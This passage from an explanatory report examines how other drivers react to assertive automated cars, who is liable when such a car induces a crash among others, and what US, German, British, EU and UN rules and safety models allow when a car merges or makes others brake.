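| Merging car | How participants rated it | What German drivers did | What British drivers did |
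|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed to 50 km/h | Most cooperative, least critical | Always stayed ahead of it | About a third braked so hard that it went first |
| Held its speed | Less cooperative, more critical | Mostly accelerated to stay ahead | Let it in ahead more often than the Germans did |
| Sped up to 130 km/h | Less cooperative, more critical | Always let it in ahead | Mostly let it in, but a few outran it |

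The bottom row shows why compliance is weak evidence of approval. Every German driver let the accelerating car go first, although they disliked its behaviour compared with slowing down. An engineer who counted only successful merges would have concluded that speeding up worked perfectly. However, the drivers may have had little choice, because a car doing 130 km/h may simply have pulled ahead of them.

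Three of the four accidents in the British simulator happened when a merging car held its speed beside the participant (the middle row), and two of those three cars had no light band. A car that neither pulls ahead nor drops back leaves the other driver to guess who will go first. This supports Waymo's view that hesitation has drawbacks, but slowing down early would also have made the order clear, and people liked it better.

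The results were less clear when participants were merging. German drivers rated a car on the motorway as most cooperative if it slowed to let them in. British drivers' ratings of the three behaviours didn't differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.089 for cooperation). Ehrhardt and colleagues think the roads may partly explain this, because British slip roads usually have two lanes and some participants forced their way across before the other car had done anything.

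The light band had small and inconsistent effects. German drivers already on the motorway kept a larger distance from the merging car when it had the band (*p* = 0.003), but British drivers didn't. The German result is the opposite of what Alhuraish and colleagues found around Waymos, where drivers cut in closer. Both results may be right, since the German participants had presumably had little chance to learn how automated cars behave, while many drivers in Waymo's cities have had years to learn.

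British participants rated merging cars as slightly more cooperative when they had the band, even though the driving was the same (*p* = 0.035). It is unclear which behaviour produced the difference, because the results section attributes it to cars that held their speed and the discussion attributes it to cars that slowed down. The test behind the first account is weak, because its *p*-value of 0.039 is valid only if the researchers predicted the direction in advance. It is safer to say that these drivers didn't rate cars lower for being automated.

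In a questionnaire after the driving, British participants said they would most like a merging car to speed up and ranked slowing down second, although they had rated slowing down as clearly more cooperative a few minutes earlier. Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that people need to experience a situation before their opinion of it means much. This is a reason to be careful with surveys about robotaxis that include many people who have never encountered one.

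Ehrhardt's thesis combines this work with an online video study, and people preferred defensive driving throughout. They preferred a car that changed lanes slowly, in the middle of the slip road, to one that moved across quickly. This fits the earlier narrow-passage studies, where drivers felt safer with a car that moved aside as it slowed, and the Delft experiment, where some participants disliked a car that slowed as if to yield but then didn't.

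The participants rated how considerate another car was *to them*, so they naturally preferred the one that let them go first. Their ratings don't show that cars should always give way, because they leave out the drivers behind. Drivers queuing behind a car that slows to 50 km/h at the entrance to a motorway might well prefer Waymo's approach.

Companies have little evidence about whether other drivers accept assertive cars on real roads, though this is what they most need to know. Simulator studies record short encounters with strangers' cars that carry no real passengers, and they measure liking, perceived danger and compliance, but hardly ever consent. Recordings from real roads, such as the ones Waymo publishes, show what drivers did but not what they thought of it. Passengers can rate a robotaxi trip in the app as soon as it ends, and they can switch to another service. A driver who had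 to brake for the robotaxi has no similar way to give feedback, so Waymo and Tesla can easily make the ride better for passengers and driving worse for others without noticing.

### Complaints from the wider public

General surveys don't fill this gap, because they tend to ask people to imagine themselves as passengers. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to. Most of them had never ridden in one. A person could also refuse to ride in a robotaxi but be content to share a road with it, or the reverse.

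Complaints from cities with robotaxis are more concrete. The Austin Chronicle reports that the school district counted 19 times in autumn 2025 that a Waymo passed a stopped school bus, once just after a student had crossed in front. A police lieutenant said the cars obey traffic signals more than they obey officers directing traffic. According to a fire official, a Waymo drove into a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. NHTSA opened an investigation into the school bus incidents, and Waymo said a software update could fix the problem, according to MotorBiscuit.

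These are serious complaints, but few of them are clearly about assertive driving. A car that passes a school bus may have failed to recognise the stop sign on the bus's side, and the one on the hose had driven into the wrong place by mistake. Residents alarmed by a robotaxi may not care whether it made a mistake or was driving assertively, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator. Better sensors or training might fix a mistake, while assertive driving comes from a company's decision about how much others should have to accommodate its cars.

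Complaint counts also don't give a rate. The nineteen school bus cases are worrying because each put children at risk, but they don't show whether Waymos do this more often than human drivers. Officials record what they happen to see, and a robotaxi is far easier to identify and remember than an ordinary car. A driver who loses three seconds to an assertive merge won't write to the city about it, so the most common ill effects of assertive driving are the least likely to appear in the records.

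Perhaps affected drivers have consented in a more general way. Everyone who drives accepts that others will merge in front of them, take their turn at stop signs and occasionally make them wait, and nobody expects to be asked each time. This is a fair reply to someone who objects to a robotaxi merely because it goes when it has the right of way. It doesn't justify a rolling stop or speeding, since people have accepted only driving that more or less follows the rules. Many people also have to use the roads to get to work, so their agreement isn't entirely free.

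Researchers could find out much more by asking the drivers themselves. They could recruit people with dashboard cameras in Austin or San Francisco, pick out the moments when a robotaxi made them brake or wait, and show them the clips that evening. They could then ask whether the drivers minded, whether they felt safe, and whether they would let the company's cars keep doing this if they could forbid it. Favorable answers would give the company better grounds for its driving style than the fact that people got out of the way.

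## Who is liable when an automated car induces a crash

Most drivers who brake for an assertive car lose only a few seconds, but sometimes the vehicle behind them can't stop in time. Suppose an automated car edges into a lane, the driver already there brakes hard, and a third car hits the braking car from behind, while the automated car drives on without touching either of them.

To put numbers on it, the middle and rear cars are both travelling at 15 metres per second, 12 metres apart, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the rear driver then brakes exactly as the middle driver did, the gap between them shrinks by

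gap lost = drop in the middle car's speed × reaction time

The middle driver slows by 10 metres per second, which uses up 15 metres of the gap to the rear car, so the cars collide. Slowing by 3 metres per second would have used up only 4.5 metres, and they would not have collided. The rear driver could have prevented the crash by staying further back, as could the automated car by waiting or by merging gently enough for the middle driver to slow by less than 8 metres per second.

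### Negligence in the United States

An American court would probably treat this first as a case of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The middle driver would sue the rear driver and perhaps the company that runs the automated car.

Duty is easy to establish, since anyone who puts a vehicle on the road owes reasonable care to the people it could foreseeably injure. Breach is harder to show. State traffic codes generally allow a lane change only when it is reasonably safe, but any merge into dense traffic makes somebody slow down a little, so slight slowing can't be enough to prove breach. A merge that makes a driver lose two-thirds of their speed is more plausibly a breach.

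The law is unsettled on whether a court should judge the car against a reasonable human driver or against what its sensors make possible. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) predicted that courts would set a relatively high standard for anticipating accidents, because people expect automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. A higher standard could decide this case, because a human who is merging watches the nearest car and may hardly see the one behind it, while roof sensors may well detect both.

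The company would argue that tailgating caused the crash. This argument should reduce the company's share of liability but is unlikely to eliminate it. Courts ask whether harm of this general kind was foreseeable, and tailgating is common on busy roads.

Lack of contact is no defence in principle, but it makes the case harder to prove. The middle driver has to show that the automated car was there and that its movement made them brake. If the car that started a crash has left, insurance may not help either. In California, for example, uninsured-driver cover applies to an unidentified vehicle only if that vehicle made physical contact. A robotaxi is easy to identify, and its cameras probably recorded what happened, but the company holds the recordings.

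Many states also presume that a driver who hits someone from behind was negligent. The rear driver can rebut this, for instance by showing that another vehicle created an emergency, but the presumption makes the rear driver the obvious person for the middle driver's insurer to sue. The two human drivers' insurers may therefore settle without mentioning the automated car. If that happens often, liability will give a company little reason to make its cars merge more gently.

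Suppose the case goes to trial, the middle driver has lost $100,000, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the company and 70% on the rear driver. In some states the company pays only its $30,000 share, but in others the middle driver can collect the full $100,000 from the company, which matters if the rear driver has no money. The rear driver might also sue the company over their own $20,000 loss. In California they could recover 30% of it, or $6,000, but most states give nothing to a claimant who was mostly at fault, and a few give nothing to a claimant who was at all at fault.

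### A design that counts on others to brake

The middle driver could also argue that the car's design was defective. Many US courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

Before merging, the software could instead estimate how much the middle driver will slow, multiply that by a typical reaction time, and wait if the result is larger than the gap between that driver and the rear car. Designers could also extend Sun and colleagues' courtesy term to cover the rear car.

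The company could make two fair points in defense of merging in general. A car that never inconveniences anyone will sit on the ramp and become a hazard itself, and Skadden notes that product liability law accepts that no product can be completely safe. Neither point explains why the car should merge when its sensors show someone following too closely behind the driver it predicts will brake.

A design that counts on others to yield has already contributed to a crash. In 2016, a Google test car moved into the path of a bus. The test driver didn't take over because he believed the bus would slow down and let the car in, as Webb recounts in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology. They collided three seconds later, and Google accepted some responsibility. It later said it had changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. US federal courts generally don't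 let a claimant use a later fix like this to prove that the original design was defective, but such a fix does put a company on notice about its next design.

### Nilsson v. General Motors

The first known US lawsuit over a self-driving car crash also involved a lane change, though in that case the vehicles touched. On 7 December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt driven by software from GM's subsidiary Cruise was in the centre lane of Oak Street in San Francisco, with a safety driver at the wheel. It began to move left into a gap. According to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, the gap shrank, so the car abandoned the lane change and moved back into the centre lane, where it collided with a motorcycle passing on the right.

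The motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued GM in federal court in January 2018. A press release from his law firm, *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018), quotes the complaint. Nilsson had been riding behind the Bolt and continued straight after it left the lane. He alleged that GM had a duty to him to make its vehicle obey traffic law, and breached that duty when the car "veered into an adjacent lane of traffic without regard for a passing motorist". He said he had injured his neck and shoulder and had to take disability leave.

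GM gave California's regulator a different account, in which Nilsson was riding between two lanes when he moved into the centre lane, brushed the side of the car and fell over. GM also said the police report put him at fault for passing on the right when it wasn't safe.

Nilsson's complaint made a single claim, for negligence, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. In effect, he accused the car of driving badly and held GM, its manufacturer, responsible as if the company had been driving. He didn't plead a design defect, so the suit didn't directly challenge how the software decided to start and abandon lane changes.

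The two sides told the court at the end of May 2018 that they had settled. Jalopnik's *GM Settles Lawsuit With Motorcyclist Over Crash With Self-Driving Chevy Bolt* (2018) quotes their filing, in which they promised a dismissal "with prejudice" by 29 June, meaning Nilsson couldn't bring the claim again. GM hadn't admitted fault.

A trial might have settled whether reasonable care extends to reactions that a car causes unintentionally. By Nilsson's account, the Bolt opened a space, he moved into it, and the car moved back. Nothing suggests that GM's software opened the space to get him to move forward, so his move was a side effect. But a driver who starts to leave a lane can expect someone behind to fill it, and reasonable care probably includes checking before coming back. No US court seems to have ruled since then on a crash between other people that an automated car induced.

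### Keeper liability in Germany

In Germany, the middle driver wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. The keeper of a vehicle, roughly the person or company that runs it, is liable for harm caused by its operation, except in cases of force majeure. Software faults generally don't count as force majeure, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

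Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) has ruled on almost the same chain of events with human drivers. Its judgment of 3 December 2024, published by Haufe, concerned a woman who drove into the oncoming lane to get round a stopped refuse lorry. An oncoming car braked hard, and the motorcyclist behind it braked so hard that his wheels locked. He fell and was seriously injured, although none of the vehicles collided.

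The court held that keeper liability applied in principle. The woman's driving had influenced the motorcyclist's braking indirectly, through the car between them, and that was enough. It didn't matter that he may have panicked, or that, as the defendants argued, the driver ahead of him had braked for no good reason.

The Bundesgerichtshof set out a limit to this liability in *Haftung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2016). The vehicle's driving must have contributed to the harm, and its mere presence at the scene is not enough. In that case, a motorcyclist ran onto the verge while overtaking another motorcycle, which was itself overtaking a car. The other rider was liable if she had made him swerve, but not if he had simply chosen to swing wide. The court sent the case back because the lower court had ignored an expert's evidence that he had swerved and braked in an emergency.

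The 2016 judgment also lists earlier rulings that are closely relevant to automated cars. One treats driving that could look like the start of overtaking as a typical danger to faster traffic behind. Another held a keeper liable for a small swerve out of lane that triggered an unnecessary reaction. By this standard, the keeper of the edging car in the example would almost certainly be liable. The keeper of Sadigh and colleagues' probing car, which drifts towards another lane to test a human driver's attention, might be liable too.

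How much the keeper must pay is a separate question. The appeal court in Celle had put 40% of the damage on the woman's side, but the Bundesgerichtshof set this aside after both sides appealed. It agreed that a rider who falls while following a braking car, and misses it only by luck, can face the same presumption of fault as one who hits it. But the finding that this rider would have hit the car rested on a contradictory expert report, which had assumed that he was following at six or seven metres. The Celle court had also reinterpreted a witness's account of the woman's overtaking without hearing the witness again.

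In the three-car example, the rear driver did hit the car ahead, so the presumption would apply more easily. A keeper can escape a share of the liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, but the test is strict. The court asks whether an ideal driver would have got into the situation at all, and an ideal driver probably wouldn't merge in a way that depended on a stranger braking hard.

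The human "technical supervisor" who monitors a driverless car from outside can also be liable for neglecting their duties. For these cars, German law doubles the usual cap on the keeper's liability for personal injury, to €10 million. These rules were still mostly theoretical in April 2026, when no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for driverless use.

The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, these attempts are often slow and often fail, because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The victim gets paid, but the manufacturer, which decided how assertively the car merges, may never have to pay.

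### The insurer pays first in Britain

In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer pay first. Under section 2, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to anyone who suffers damage as a result. The vehicle must have caused the accident, but the section doesn't mention fault or contact.

Under section 8, an accident "caused by" an automated vehicle includes one that the vehicle partly caused. If the edging partly caused the collision, the middle driver could claim their whole loss, say £100,000, from the automated car's insurer, even if the rear driver was mostly to blame. The insurer could then claim against the rear driver, under a right of recovery that HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) describes. The rear driver could also claim from the insurer for their own injuries,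 with a reduction for tailgating.

The Act doesn't define how much a vehicle must contribute to an accident to "partly cause" it. An insurer could argue that the car was merely present when someone else drove badly, much as the German court distinguished presence from influence. That argument would be weak if the car's plan had depended on the middle driver braking.

The scheme also covers only vehicles on an official list, and only while they are in a mode that no person needs to monitor. If a Tesla on supervised driver assistance made the same merge, the middle driver would have to sue under ordinary negligence law, even though the danger would be the same.

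### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), allows claims directly against the manufacturer. It applies alongside keeper liability, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. In February 2026, Germany's government introduced a bill to adopt the directive, and the bill was still going through parliament in June, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

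Article 4 defines software as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 5 lets anyone who suffers damage from the defect claim compensation, so the middle driver can claim without having bought the product. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

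Two other provisions would change the result of the example. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the way the car merges is a defect, the middle driver can recover the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, which must then pursue the rear driver under national law. The rear driver's claim is weaker, since a court may reduce or refuse it because that driver was at fault for tailgating.

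Under Article 11, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence for software that it still controls, so a company that makes its cars more assertive through an update remains responsible for the change.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Cars already on the road by then stay under the 1985 directive, though lawyers will probably argue over which rules apply if an old car later receives a substantially different driving style.

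The manufacturer's best defence would be that an ordinary driver is entitled to expect safe merging, but not merging that never makes anyone brake. This is reasonable, and the dispute would again depend on how hard the middle driver had to brake and whether the car could detect who was behind.

### Who hits whom, and whom people blame

Courts and insurers will compare any crash with the general record, in which other drivers often rear-end automated cars. In 2024, Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 23 most serious crashes and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 16 of them.

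Waymo's supporters attribute this figure to careless human drivers, while critics suspect that the cars brake unexpectedly. Each explanation could be right for different crashes. Alhuraish and colleagues found that Waymos slow down slightly more than human-driven vehicles after a cut-in, which gives the critics some support.

The share of a car's crashes that are rear-end strikes can't settle the argument, because it depends on how many other crashes the car has. Suppose a human driver is struck from behind once per million miles and has three other crashes over the same distance, so that rear-end strikes make up 25% of the total. An automated car struck from behind as often, but with only 0.4 other crashes per million miles, would have a share of 71%. Comparing rates per mile on the same roads would be fairer, and a useful study would also record whether the automated car braked harder than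 the traffic ahead required.

None of these figures would include the three-car crash, because they count only collisions that involved the Waymo itself. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order does cover a vehicle whose steering or braking contributes to someone else's collision. But the company has to learn of the collision first, and its car may have driven away before anyone checks the damage.

Experiments on blame give only a rough idea of how a jury would divide it. In the best-known one, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made an error, people blamed the machine less. If jurors reasoned the same way, they would give the rear driver more than their fair share of the blame. But the human in that study was responsible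 for the automated car, and the rear driver is not. In Liu's survey, people expected to be angrier with automated cars, which suggests that jurors might instead blame the car more.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same three-car crash, telling half of them that a human was driving the first car, and asking each group to divide $100,000. They could also tell some participants that the first car had predicted the braking.

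### Is a predicted reaction evidence of foresight or of care?

A human who forced the middle driver to brake could plausibly claim not to have expected the braking, but a company whose car uses a planner like Berkeley's would struggle to claim this, because the software chose the merge by calculating how the other driver would respond.

A record of that calculation would show that the braking was foreseeable. It is less clear whether the crash was, because it also depended on the rear car. The Berkeley planner modelled only one other driver, so its record would contain nothing about anyone behind that driver. The company could truthfully say that its software never predicted a collision. The middle driver could answer that a car that relies on someone braking should check whether there is room behind them.

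But predicting how others will react is also part of driving carefully, and a car that merges without considering the driver beside it is worse than one that does. So a prediction shouldn't count as an admission of fault. What the software predicted and what it did next matter more. In each of these invented records, the middle driver slows by 10 metres per second.

| What the software predicted | What the car did | What this suggests |
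|---|---|---|
| The driver would slow by 2 m/s | Merged gradually, with room to retreat | Reasonable care, if such errors are rare |
| A 90% chance that the driver would slow by 2 m/s, and a 10% chance of no reaction | Merged with no room to retreat | A gamble with the driver's safety |
| The driver would slow by 10 m/s | Merged anyway | Strong evidence of negligence |

Even a clear record of the planner's predictions can mislead a jury, because a planner that samples hundreds of possible futures will often have considered one in which somebody crashed, and a lawyer could show the jury only that one. The fleet's history is better evidence. If drivers had braked hard after one in every 50 merges by the company's cars, the company knew or should have known that its predictions were too optimistic, whatever the software predicted before the crash.

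In court, the car's reward function may damage the company's case more than any single prediction. A jury might react badly if it learns that the designers gave the other driver's inconvenience a weight of zero. Walker Smith (2017) refers to a companion article, *The Trolley and the Pinto*, on cost-benefit analysis in automated driving. The Pinto was a small Ford of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end crashes. A California jury awarded large punitive damages after hearing evidence that Ford had held back cheap improvements to save money. A company that gives other people's safety a substantial weight, and records why, should be in a much better legal position than Ford was.

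The middle driver still has to get the records. Under Article 9 of the revised directive, a claimant with a plausible case can require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can order the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But the manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has. Germany requires cars that can hand control back to a driver to store data such as position, when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. This data wouldn't explain why a car edged left.

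Companies therefore have some reason to keep fewer records, or to use software whose predictions nobody can interpret. Article 10 partly counters this by requiring courts to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons. A more direct remedy would be to require companies to save the software's predictions whenever a nearby driver brakes hard after one of their cars merges. The car's sensors could trigger this, so the record would exist even if the company didn't yet know of a crash.

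## What the law and safety standards allow an automated car to do

Traffic law, technical standards and vehicle approval rules together set how much an automated car may make other people brake or wait. Hardly any of them mention influence itself, so the limits usually have to be inferred from rules about merging, priority and disruption. Liability rules apply later, to decide who pays after a merge goes wrong.

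### Ordinary traffic law

Legislators wrote traffic codes for human drivers, but the same duties apply when software drives. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers who change lanes to make sure they "will not force another road user to change course or speed". The rule is advisory, and a car that followed it literally would wait a long time on a busy ramp. The next rule recommends merging in turn when traffic is moving very slowly.

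Germany's road traffic regulations are more openly permissive. Drivers may not endanger anyone, and may not hinder or inconvenience others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. A driver who has to give way may go only if this doesn't endanger or substantially hinder the traffic with priority. In California, drivers may move sideways only when they can do so "with reasonable safety". A merging car is therefore allowed to slow somebody down a little in all three places, though none of these provisions sets a numerical limit.

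The codes restrict some of the other manoeuvres that researchers have tried more tightly. German law forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason, and testing whether the driver behind is looking at a phone probably doesn't qualify. California forbids drivers to stop in a way that blocks normal traffic unless safety or the law requires it, which rules out the 18-second punishment on the bridge. Both places also restrict driving so slowly that it impedes others. Slowing down to smooth traffic waves is easier to justify, since the traffic ahead is about to stop anyway.

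The legal status of feints is less clear. A car that drifts towards the lane line but stays in its lane may break no specific rule, although the general German duty might apply if the drift made someone brake unnecessarily.

### Right of way in Mobileye's model

Software can't compute "reasonable safety" without a definition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one for Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. They thought road testing alone could never prove a car safe, because a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its car caused a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

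The model has five rules. The car must not hit someone from behind, and it must not cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way unless others give it. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

minimum distance = *ur* + *ar*²/2 + (*u* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*m*)

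Here, *u* is the rear car's speed, *w* is the front car's speed and *r* is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes at *m*, the hardest it reasonably might, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until its driver responds and then brakes at only *b*, the least braking that others can count on.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with a response time of one second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *m* = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1, or 38 metres.

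For a merge, the model also includes the sideways distance between cars. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so only the sideways gap keeps them safe, and a car that starts to close that gap has to stop moving sideways. An automated car can therefore edge towards the line and hold its position there while the driver in the next lane decides. The car may enter if that driver drops back far enough, but has to wait if the driver stays alongside.

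This kind of edging is gentler than the commitment that wins a game of chicken, and close to a nudge, because the driver can refuse without risking a crash.

Even under "given, not taken", the driver with priority may still have to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that where two roads meet, a car without priority should be able to merge if the other can stop in time, and they call this crucial in dense traffic. They think it is over-cautious to say that a careful car must never affect anyone. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists this as a sixth rule, that a car changing lanes shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) sums up the result by saying that a car may drive assertively but must not drive aggressively.

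If the merging car enters at the minimum distance and is the slower of the two, the model requires the driver behind to brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again. With the values above, *b* is 4 metres per second squared, about the same as the braking in the Delft experiment. The value assumed for *b* therefore also limits how hard the car may make other drivers brake. If engineers assume that drivers will brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the minimum distance at 15 metres per second rises from 38 metres to 50.

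### What the proofs leave out

The model is appealing because mathematicians can prove things about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to show that cars in a line don't collide if they obey the following-distance rule. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the safety proofs also assume that other vehicles behave responsibly, and real drivers often don't.

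In dense traffic moving at 5 metres per second, the same values require a gap of 10.6 metres behind the merging car alone. In the traffic jam described at the start, where cars were sometimes less than 2 metres apart, a driver would have to drop back a long way before a car following the model could enter. Human drivers merge into much smaller gaps, so a model meant to prevent timid driving might still leave a car stuck on the ramp.

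The model also treats vehicles in pairs, so the car works out its duties to each neighbouring vehicle separately. This keeps the computation manageable and the proof valid. In the three-car crash from the discussion of liability, the rear driver would be responsible under the model, having followed far more closely than it allows. The merging car would have to keep a safe distance from the middle driver, but it would have no specific duty to check whether someone was tailgating that driver, unless the fifth rule, about avoidable accidents, requires it.

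### Reasonable assumptions about other people

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, because each one sets what a driver can expect from everybody else. The engineering association IEEE did part of this in IEEE 2846, a standard it published in 2022. The standard lists the behavior that designers of a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, how quickly others respond and how fast they may move sideways. Designers can state their assumptions this way whether they use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or another model.

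IEEE 2846 is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it, and it doesn't set numbers for how other drivers are assumed to behave. A company could comply while assuming that other drivers react quickly and brake hard for its cars. But the assumption would be written down, so a regulator could challenge it.

### A braking limit for lane changes

UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, publishes Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems. The regulation allows these systems to drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. Since January 2023, it has also allowed them to change lanes.

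The system must aim "not to make an approaching vehicle in the target lane decelerate", particularly when the lane change isn't urgent. If traffic makes some slowing necessary, the approaching driver must not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. In the calculation, that driver has 0.4 seconds before braking starts if the automated car has been visibly moving sideways for a second, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The gap between the two vehicles must never be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in one second. When the automated car is changing lanes to stop safely, the braking limit rises to 3.7 metres per second squared.

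Suppose the automated car is doing 5 metres per second and a driver is approaching in the next lane at 15. The minimum gap is

(10 × 0.4) + 10²/(2 × 3) + (5 × 1) = 25.7 metres

The driver loses two-thirds of their speed over about three seconds, the same drop as in the three-car crash, and the lane change still meets the regulation's specific limits. A tailgater who copied the braking as late as in that example would still hit the driver, because the regulation limits how sharply the driver has to brake, not how much speed they lose. Gentler braking does give an alert rear driver more time to brake harder than the driver in front. An approval authority could also object under the regulation's general requirements that a lane change be manageable for other road users and free of unreasonable risk.

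Several smaller provisions relate to honesty. The car must have a reason to change lanes, must signal, and must aim to keep a steady position in its lane so that it doesn't confuse people. Together, these rules largely prevent it from drifting sideways to test a driver's attention. The sideways movement in a lane change should also be one continuous motion, which discourages even the edging and waiting that Mobileye's model allows. The car may begin the lane-change procedure when it expects a space to open shortly, so it shows that it needs room mainly by using its indicator.

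*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies the same lane-change limits to fully automated vehicles and adds a rule for turning and merging at junctions. Traffic with priority "should not have to decelerate", but the calculation allows for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, that driver needs 60 metres to stop, the distance a car covers in four seconds at that speed. Manufacturers can use other values if they document their reasons and show that the vehicle is still safe. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from March 2026.

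The original text also forbids software from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside. It has no similar rule for delay, so a company may design its cars to consider only their own passengers' delays, provided the cars avoid disrupting the flow of traffic.

### The new UN regulation isn't in force yet

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. A UN Regulation is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation is for a group that includes the United States.

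The United Nations (2026) still called the first text a draft, numbered 185, in an official notice dated 30 July, after the forum's vote. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. So as of December 2026, no car can have approval under it.

The new rules are less specific about individual manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), negotiators chose to rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes a requirement from the draft Global Technical Regulation that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. German judges have had to settle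 case by case questions like whether a car "causes" a collision between two vehicles behind it.

The provision that comes closest to addressing influence prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. The British delegation was concerned enough about it to propose clearer guidance in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal explains that the ban still allows normal interaction, such as merging from a ramp, even if other road users have to adjust their speed. An earlier wording mistakenly said "prevent" instead of "allow", which reversed the meaning.

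That guidance isn't final either. The forum was due to consider the full document in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even then, deciding what counts as "normal" will require some evidence about how much human drivers slow each other down.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

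The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Authorisation also changes who is legally responsible for how the vehicle behaves, according to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024).

The transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when deciding what is safe. The Act requires ministers to write it with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads will be safer overall. The government published a draft, *Automated vehicles*, on 17 June 2026. The consultation ran until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the whole framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the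 Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

Three of the ten draft principles matter most here. Vehicles should behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly, which counts against feints and slowing as if to yield and then speeding up. They should interact safely with all road users and be considerate around those most at risk. They should also follow traffic law and the Highway Code.

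This last principle could have a larger effect than perhaps intended, because before authorising a car a minister would have to consider the Highway Code's advice not to make others change speed. A strict minister could use that advice against assertive merging, while a lenient one could point out that careful drivers make each other slow down every day. The draft doesn't specify which reading is right.

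The government decided against a numerical safety target, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a company has met one. That is a good reason not to set a target for rare crashes, but a weaker reason not to measure how often a car makes others brake, since this happens many times a day.

### Germany's rule for a blocked lane

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a vehicle to be able to obey the traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping, and the human technical supervisor can then approve another manoeuvre. A German robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van couldn't decide on its own to cross a solid line, which Waymo says its cars sometimes do. This makes a person responsible for the decision, though drivers behind the van may have to wait for that person to make it.

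The duty to obey traffic rules includes the general ban on avoidable hindrance. This is probably the most useful wording in any of these codes for judging influence, because it allows a car to inconvenience somebody only if it *needs* to. That need would be hard to show if the car merged ahead of a driver when it could easily have merged behind.
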